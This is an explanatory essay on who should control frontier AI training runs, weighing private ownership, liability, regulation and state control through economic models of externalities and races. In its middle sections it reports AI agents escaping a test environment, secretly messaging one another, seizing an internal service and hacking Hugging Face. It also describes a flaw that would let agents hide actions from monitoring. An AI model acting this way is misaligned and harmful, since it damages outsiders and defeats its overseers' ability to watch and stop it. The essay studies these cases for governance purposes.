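# Who should control frontier AI training runs: private owners, the state or someone else

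## What does it mean to control a training run?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that anyone with enough hardware can load and use. A frontier run is one meant to produce a model that matches or beats the most capable models of the day. Five American companies probably have more computing power for this than any other developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind division; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. All five are in private hands, and they decide largely for themselves what to train and when.

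Part of the risk falls on people outside the companies. In 2026, models from several of these developers broke into other organisations' computers, and some of the chief executives talk openly about much worse outcomes. One of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself. The possible answers range from leaving the companies alone and suing them when something goes wrong, through licences and public shareholdings, to a government project or a laboratory jointly owned by several countries.

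### What a frontier run needs

Training starts with a network whose weights are close to random. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and the chips measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. In the second stage, post-training, the developer rewards the answers and actions it wants. Both stages need chips, electricity, data and people who know how to keep the run from failing halfway.

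Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 spending. It also puts the data centres OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, about what two large nuclear reactors generate. OpenAI uses much of that capacity to answer customers' questions rather than to train models.

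The training run itself costs less than the research around it. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive single run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Many large firms and most rich governments could afford that. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, generating artificial training data, and other research. They found that final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These figures cover only three companies and measure dollars rather than calculations. Still, the scarce resources seem to be a standing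 fleet of chips and staff who know which experiments are worth running.

A rule that covers only the final, named run would miss most of the spending. Controlling the frontier run also does not guarantee control of the copies that follow, because a rival who learns from the leader what works could, in principle, repeat it for a fraction of the price. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found the evidence inconclusive.

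Costs also keep climbing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some of that growth came from longer runs, but runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that limit by about 2027. After that, growth at the old pace would take still more chips, which developers commit to years ahead. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Universities cannot find lenders, landlords and shareholders to back commitments so much larger than their revenue,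 charities would struggle to, and very few other organisations can.

### Eight rights, and who holds them

Control of a training run consists of at least eight separate powers, or decision rights, which different parties can hold, just as the owner, tenant, bank and planning office each decide different things about a house. The table shows who holds them at an American developer that rents most of its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google and Meta mostly own their chips, so the cloud provider entries in the right-hand column largely don't apply to them.

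| Decision right | Who mainly holds it | Who else has a hand on it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | The chief executive and senior managers, under the board | Investors who supply the money; no federal licence stands in the way |
| Scale it up | Management, within the chips and power it has under contract | Cloud providers, chip makers, power companies |
| Inspect it | The company's own staff | Outside evaluators and US agencies, where the company lets them in |
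| Stop it | Management and the board | The cloud provider, which can physically switch off the machines; a government that finds a legal ground |
| Secure the weights | The company's security staff | The cloud provider whose buildings house the weights |
| Release the model | Management | Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House, case by case |
| Direct its uses | The company, through its terms of use | Large customers, above all the military |
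| Take the profit | Ordinary shareholders, including founders | The cloud provider, through rent; the state, through tax |

Contracts and laws settle some of these decisions in advance but leave many open. Economists call the right to make the remaining decisions residual control, and they treat it as the core of ownership. The right to start a run is mostly residual control. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's filing as meaning that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. In both cases, Anthropic held the right to decide whether to slow down.

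"Anthropic" is an imprecise term here, because the people who own the company and the people who run it only partly overlap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The founders hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither the trust's shares nor that special share gives any claim on profits. The big business partners hold mainly stock that has such a claim but, with narrow exceptions, no vote. Public investors get a claim on profits and a minority of the votes. An investor could therefore buy billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic stock without gaining the power to start, stop or inspect a training run.

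Cloud providers have more power over AI developers than an organisation chart suggests. Amazon's cloud division, which rents Anthropic much of its computing, reportedly alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 before the government restricted access to the model in June 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests from this that cloud providers may become quasi-regulators. It also concludes that nobody could say who had the authority to release, delay or restrict the model, and that companies, agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised an answer. The release row of the table therefore describes a habit that is about a year old at most.

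Inspection depends on developers' consent. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal and external auditors that the heads of the largest companies signed with President Trump in September. A right to inspect is weak if the company can withdraw it, though a company that refuses the government access may face consequences elsewhere.

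Customers can dispute a developer's right to decide how its model is used. Early in 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over two uses it would not permit, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review notes on the military's side that a customer can argue a supplier should have no veto over lawful national-security work. Owning the weights does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what ownership entitles the developer to refuse.

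Security differs from the other seven because its failure can end several of them at once. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, retrain it and publish it, and no board or regulator can take the copy back. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript from December 2026, treats it as entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. That is only a suspicion, but any new owner, public or private, would inherit the risk of theft.

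### Costs that land on other people

It matters who holds these rights because the holder may not bear the consequences. An external cost is a loss, or a risk of loss, to people who have no part in the decision and aren't paid for it. Suppose a run would earn its owner $10 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage is 0.001 × $20 trillion, or $20 billion. Counting only these two amounts, the world as a whole has an expected loss of $10 billion, but the owner goes ahead because it gains $10 billion.

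Internalising the cost means making the owner bear that $20 billion, through damages, a tax, a compulsory insurance premium or a change of owner, so that it enters the decision. Benefits can be external too. If the model helps to cure a disease, patients gain far more than the developer can charge them, and an owner who bore all of the harm but received only a small share of the benefit would train too little. Nobody has reliable figures for the external harms or benefits, which is a large part of why people who accept the same reasoning prefer different owners.

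### Six arrangements

The proposals for who should hold the rights differ in many details, but they fall into roughly six families.

- Under private ownership with liability, companies keep all eight rights, and courts make them pay afterwards for harm they cause.
- Under private ownership with rules, companies keep the runs, and a public authority can demand a licence, an inspection or a tax, or forbid a release. Amodei's own proposal belongs here: he would let government block models that fail safety tests and would place independent evaluators inside the companies.
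- Public, charitable or trust shareholding leaves the developer a company and puts some or all of its shares, or of its votes, with a government fund, a foundation or a trust that has some purpose besides profit.
- Soft nationalisation leaves ownership where it is while the state gains more and more control through orders, contracts, access rules and funding.
- Under state operation, a government owns the machines and the weights. It may run the training itself or hire a firm or university to do it, as the United States does at its nuclear weapons laboratories. It could build such a project from nothing or get there by nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state.
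- Under joint ownership, several states own one facility and share its costs, its votes and its results.

Real proposals combine these families. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This combines the first two families, weakening the first to obtain the second. Ball also warns against expecting any system to give absolute control of all AI development, and says that governing mostly means setting rules and incentives.

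A ban differs from all six because it would abolish the right to start certain runs instead of moving it to a new holder. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Under such a ban, someone would still need the rights to inspect runs and to stop them.

### Four tests

The people who control a training run may not bear all of its risk. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million ordinary shares, including some options, for each of Anthropic's seven founders. They could lose the value of those shares, but no more than that. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company has told investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. Officials are not obviously better placed to make the decision. A minister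 who approves a disastrous run loses their office, and people harmed in other countries had no vote.

The people carrying out a training run know the most about it, and even they understand the result imperfectly. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Transferring a right over the run from the company to someone else can therefore give it to someone who knows less, unless the staff or the information moves too.

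The third test is whether anyone other than the decision-maker has the legal power, practical means and enough warning to stop the run. In the United States, a stop after release is possible. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that two of the most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the government. Stopping a run inside a company's data centres before outsiders know it has begun is harder, and harder still if the state is doing the training.

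The last test is whether the holder can abuse the power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks stories of an AI takeover are overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will come to filter what people read and hear. His worry applies to a dominant company as well as to a government, though a government also has police and an army. This test conflicts with the third, because an authority strong enough to halt any run in the country could also halt only its opponents' runs and keep the best model for itself. A reader who mainly fears machines that nobody can control and one who mainly fears the machines' owners may therefore judge the same arrangement in opposite ways.

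## Why might a private owner take more risk than is good for everyone else?

Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, gave the standard answer in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. Owners weigh only their own gains and costs, so they continue past the point where doing more causes more harm than good overall. His examples included factory smoke and railway engine sparks that damaged nearby woods. The same reasoning applies to a training run, provided the benefits to outsiders are also counted.

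### Profit, harm and benefit

Let x be the scale of a run, measured in computation. P(x) is the profit the owner expects after paying for chips and staff and allowing for damage to itself. H(x) is the harm other people can expect, and G(x) is the benefit they can expect beyond what they pay for. The owner picks the x that maximises P(x), where one more unit of computation adds nothing to profit, so P′(x) = 0. Someone who counted everyone's gains and losses would maximise P(x) + G(x) − H(x) and stop where P′(x) + G′(x) = H′(x).

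Since P′ is zero at the owner's chosen scale, only G′ and H′, the good and harm the next unit would do to outsiders, are left to compare. The owner has gone too far if the harm is greater and stopped too early if the good is greater.

Suppose, with invented figures in billions of dollars, that a training run of scale x earns its owner a profit of P(x) = 20x − x² and does H(x) = x² of harm to others. The owner chooses x = 10, which maximizes profit, regardless of the effect on others. The best scale for everyone depends on how much outsiders gain from each unit of scale.

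| Benefit to others | Scale | Profit | Benefit | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: G = 4x | 6 (best for everyone) | 84 | 24 | 36 | 72 |
| Small: G = 4x | 10 (owner's choice) | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Large: G = 30x | 10 (owner's choice) | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Large: G = 30x | 12.5 (best for everyone) | 93.75 | 375 | 156.25 | 312.5 |

When the benefit to outsiders is small, the owner gains $16 billion by going from scale 6 to scale 10, and everyone else loses $48 billion. The run at scale 10 is still better than no run, because the total is positive. Pigou's argument therefore supports smaller or safer runs, and it supports a ban only if the harm outweighs everything else at every scale. If outsiders gain more than $20 billion per unit, the same owner with the same profits trains too little rather than too much.

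Instead of scale, x could just as well stand for another of the owner's choices, such as speed or the number of weeks of testing skipped. Pigou wanted to tax the harm, and Ronald Coase later asked when the parties could bargain over it instead.

### Inventors keep very little

The case for a large G is stronger than people who worry about AI usually acknowledge. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that, in American non-farm business over the whole post-war period, innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations (the value created beyond the cost). His calculation has innovators keeping 7% at first and a smaller share as time passes. Taken literally, his estimate implies that other people get about $44 for every dollar an innovator keeps.

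If frontier AI is like that, a private owner will leave a lot of worthwhile training undone, and slowing training further makes matters worse. Amodei made this point from personal experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that his father had died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

However, the 2.2% is an average over decades of mostly ordinary inventions, while this decision depends on the added benefit of making the next run bigger or starting it sooner. A cure that arrives six weeks late still provides most of its benefit, though not to patients who die in the meantime. A disaster on the scale that some chief executives describe might be irreversible. Some of a developer's profit also comes from customers it takes from a rival. That profit counts in P(x) but reflects no new value, so it encourages the owner to build too much even when nobody gets hurt.

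Investors can also misjudge how much a company will keep. In an example from NBER, the rise of around $6 trillion in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the surplus they created. Nordhaus's figure suggests they were very unlikely to keep that much. If the people now funding data centres are making the same mistake, they may pay for more computing than even the developers' profits justify.

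The externality argument therefore shows only that private owners have no particular reason to do the amount of training that is best for everyone. Whether they do too much or too little depends on how much harm one expects from the next training run.

### Rivals raise each other's risk

The owner in Pigou's analysis decides alone, but AI developers have rivals. When one developer hurries, the others must hurry too or lose. This pressure is a second external cost, and it can lead to disaster even if there were nobody outside the industry to harm.

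*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

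If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, from the extra chance of disaster if it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the reward for moving ahead stays the same.

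If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weak teams cut corners and the strong ones don't need to. If every team knows everything, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is then the gap between them divided by e, so a close race is a dangerous one. Putting µ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
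|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes disaster much more likely here, and halving the enmity reverses a good part of that increase. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can help slightly, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommend encouraging teams to merge, which has drawbacks that their model leaves out. They were also surprised to find that knowledge about capabilities adds to the danger.

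These percentages are not forecasts. The game has a single round, and no team can watch a rival and respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the game also affects all the teams equally, leaving each with a payoff of zero. The game leaves out the public, so the teams endanger only one another. One team would have won even if all had chosen complete safety, so as a group they gain nothing by taking the risk. Adding several billion bystanders would not change the teams' choices, but it would enormously increase the harm those choices could do.

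*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms advance their technology until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The more advanced firm's progress also creates a continuing risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. Each firm compares how fast further progress would increase its profits with how likely the disaster is. If another month of progress would raise all later profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of losing them, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the firm would like to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

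If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow. If detection is slow enough, never stopping can become the rational response to a rival that never stops, and if neither stops, disaster is certain. A firm that strongly suspects its rival would never stop will also keep going to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

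This conflicts less with the 2013 model than it seems. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about ability is dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, prompt information about conduct is mostly useful. An inspector who reported only whether a rival had stopped might supply the useful kind. But even the good outcome in the newer model is good only for the firms. Its threshold weighs their profits against the loss of those profits, and a single company with no rival would also keep going until the loss outweighed the gain.

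*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the winner's advantage is so large that waiting loses its value, and the players keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The usual theory of investment predicts instead that people will wait if the possible loss is big enough. Whether real developers act like the players in this model or like the ones who stop when they see a rival stop depends on how bad they think it is to come second.

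At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in answer to a question that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men as evidence that the firms face a coordination problem. Hassabis and Amodei might have given the same answers if they had no intention of stopping, so what the companies did is better evidence.

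### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately off and in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show who could have stopped the break-in.

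In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a test run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. The investigators shut it down and closed some of the security holes, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

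Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

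The incident is an unusually clear case of harm falling on outsiders. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, while Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision to keep testing, had to discover the break-in and replace its stolen credentials. A rule about releasing models would not have covered the main model behind the break-in, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The rights that mattered were the rights to inspect and to stop, and OpenAI held both.

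It is less clear whether the profit motive caused the attack. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have calculated that Hugging Face's losses were worth it. The staff on call misjudged what they saw, and the managers responsible for incidents didn't understand how significant the messages between agents were. Pigou's argument does imply failures like these, because a company that bears only part of the harm from an escape will spend too little on detecting one. But tired or overconfident staff in a government laboratory could have made the same mistake on 27 June. One incident at one company isn't enough to tell whether the owner's incentives or plain error was to blame, and there is no publicly owned frontier laboratory to compare it with.

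METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, published 91 pages of independent findings on the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes OpenAI's decision of 27 June, so outsiders rely mainly on the company's own account of it.

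Amodei concedes in his September essay that the July attack did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's estimate, and he competes with OpenAI, though he adds that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. If he is even roughly right, the risk is much larger than the July damage suggests, and an attack on that scale would do more damage than the responsible company earns in a year.

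### Stopping without being told to

OpenAI has paused more than once, which a company that cared only about profit and bore none of the harm would never do. It shut down the July model, and in September it suspended training of its most capable models after another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

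A private owner does consider some of the harm, because some of it falls on the company. Agents compromised OpenAI's own machines as well as Hugging Face's, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research system. It also risks legal trouble and damage to its reputation. These pressures work best after a public embarrassment, which is when OpenAI's known training pauses came, but the pauses have been short. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

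The pause also benefited people outside OpenAI. The company used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by a lot of web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected machines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI disclosed it, and Brotli's maintainers released fixed versions. Nobody outside the company pays it for this benefit, so the benefit belongs in G(x). The agents that found the flaw have the same skills as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

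Outsiders still can't tell whether 11 days were enough. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

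Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better example of restraint, because it didn't follow a disaster. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei doesn't link the delay to any incident. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and may move it again if its security isn't ready. It has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, although small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to end them.

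Anthropic is experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the one Amodei wants the law to require, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that bears the whole burden of waiting and gets only part of the benefit.

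Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But the announcement essay also mentioned that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's development of its own software, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell as that remark spread. Anthropic's shareholders may have been welcoming that news instead, so the rise doesn't show that restraint costs a company nothing.

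### When a rival keeps going

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the extra safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, but the February 2026 version dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to what the race models predict. In the version where every company knows the others' capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and a company with no lead takes none.

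The delay Anthropic announced in November doesn't show otherwise, because the company was ahead at the time. Karpf had made a similar point in September, writing that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the strength of a supposed $30 trillion market. Amodei may well be sincere, but the leader has reason to propose a slowdown either way, because it keeps its lead if everyone slows down. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were in second place.

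In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that it works better for the company in front, and being in front also speeds up the whole field. There is some evidence that such a race happens. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, though this would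 not have helped Hugging Face.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms need a quick and believable report that a rival has stopped. Outside evaluators could provide one if they had enough access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei doesn't think voluntary arrangements are enough. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone.

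## Can property rights and liability make developers pay for the harm they risk?

Amodei's remedy for careless developers is a regulator with power over all of them. People who trust property rights would start with an older approach that doesn't require an official to work out how large a training run should be. Legislators and judges decide who owns what, the people affected make deals, and anyone who suffers harm they didn't agree to can sue.

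### Bargaining over harm

Pigou wanted to tax a factory for its smoke. Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that this counts only the harm the smoke causes. Stopping the smoke also harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the worse of the two harms.

In one of Ronald Coase's examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he still keeps it only if it earns him more than that. The law affects which of them ends up richer but not the size of the herd. Economists call this the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result no matter who holds the right initially.

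In principle, the theorem works for a training run too. In the invented run with small outside benefits, shrinking from scale 10 to scale 6 costs the owner $16 billion and saves everyone else $48 billion. If the owner has the right to train, outsiders could offer $30 billion for the smaller run, and both sides would gain. If outsiders have the right to forbid the run, the owner has to buy their consent. At scale 6 they are $12 billion worse off and the owner earns $84 billion, so it can compensate them. Scale 7 would add $7 billion of profit but $9 billion of net harm, so the owner stops at 6 here too.

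Relying on property rights and liability to govern training runs has advantages. Developers know far more about their models than a ministry does. Share prices reflect expectations, so a decision that risks harm in 2030 can cost a developer's owners money in 2026, while the minister responsible may expect to have left office before the harm occurs. People can sue a private owner, but governments are often immune from suit. And if training a model requires no permit, a government can't reserve permits for its friends, which is an advantage for anyone who shares LeCun's fear of centralised control.

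Some AI harms also fall on people who can bargain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Two companies that can identify each other and measure their losses can settle without a regulator.

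The rest of the world would save $48 billion, but that comes to only $6 each for about eight billion people. Nobody will spend an afternoon negotiating for $6, and everyone would do better by letting the others pay. Giving each person a veto instead would create another problem, since one person could then hold out for a fortune.

It also isn't clear what right the parties would be trading. Courts usually hear from people who have already suffered damage, and much less often from people who complain of a one-in-a-thousand chance of it. The size of the risk is also unknown, and the developer, who knows most about it, would gain by exaggerating it when paid to hold back and by hiding it when paying for permission. Even an honest deal with one developer would leave its rivals training, and might attract new ones hoping to be paid to stop. Future generations can't take part in the negotiation.

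Medema (2020) explains in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never set out to offer a theorem. He used costless bargaining as a fiction to show that the Pigouvian tradition was, in his view, equally fictional. Real bargaining has costs, so the choice is between imperfect arrangements, of which lawsuits are the closest to property rights.

### Careful or not, who pays?

Courts set damages after the harm has happened, when it is too late to bargain. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to blasting and a few other unusually dangerous activities.

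Negligence and strict liability differ most for a developer that takes reasonable care. Under negligence, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to train less. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, which discourages activity that isn't worth the remaining risk. This is a central point of *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980).

Negligence also requires a court to determine what reasonable care is. A negligence case over the Hugging Face attack would depend on whether competent engineers would have stopped the test run after the alarm of 27 June, and there is no long-established practice against which to judge OpenAI's staff. Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide whether the staff took reasonable care, but a victim would still have to prove that the agents caused the loss and how large it was.

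Strict liability can discourage worthwhile training runs because it makes developers pay for harm to outsiders, while nobody pays them for the benefits outsiders receive. This concern is more serious if Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations applies to frontier AI.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

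Liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to developers, who understand their models better than any agency does. That advantage is smaller for the worst risks, which even developers understand poorly, though better than anyone else. An inspector who visited all the developers could also learn things that each hides from the others.

Developers may escape lawsuits for the harm they cause, which favours regulation over liability. Hugging Face, the victim of one of the best-documented AI accidents so far, at first didn't know whom to sue and didn't sue once it knew. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, who founded the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), attributed this to "structural reasons". Suing would be harder still if the harm were spread thinly over millions of people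 or appeared years later through a stolen copy of the weights, and impossible after human extinction.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because a regulator needs funding every year, while lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong. Shavell counts lawyers, the litigants' own time and the courts among the costs of lawsuits. But the saving is largest where a regulator would have to inspect thousands of small firms, and the United States has about five frontier developers. Even a lavish inspection budget of $1 billion a year would be a fiftieth of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026.

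The strongest objection to relying on liability alone is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator knows too little about each firm's risk, while firms may escape a suit or be unable to pay. A uniform rule sets a minimum standard for every firm, and the threat of damages pushes some firms to do more than the rule requires.

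### What a trillion-dollar company can't pay

Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can't pay more than that, whatever a court awards. Its expected liability is therefore at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is a tenth of the expected loss. It will go ahead with a run that earns it $2 billion, although the expected loss is five times as large.

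Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that under strict liability, injurers take too little care whenever their assets are smaller than the harm, but under negligence they do so only when their assets fall below a lower threshold.

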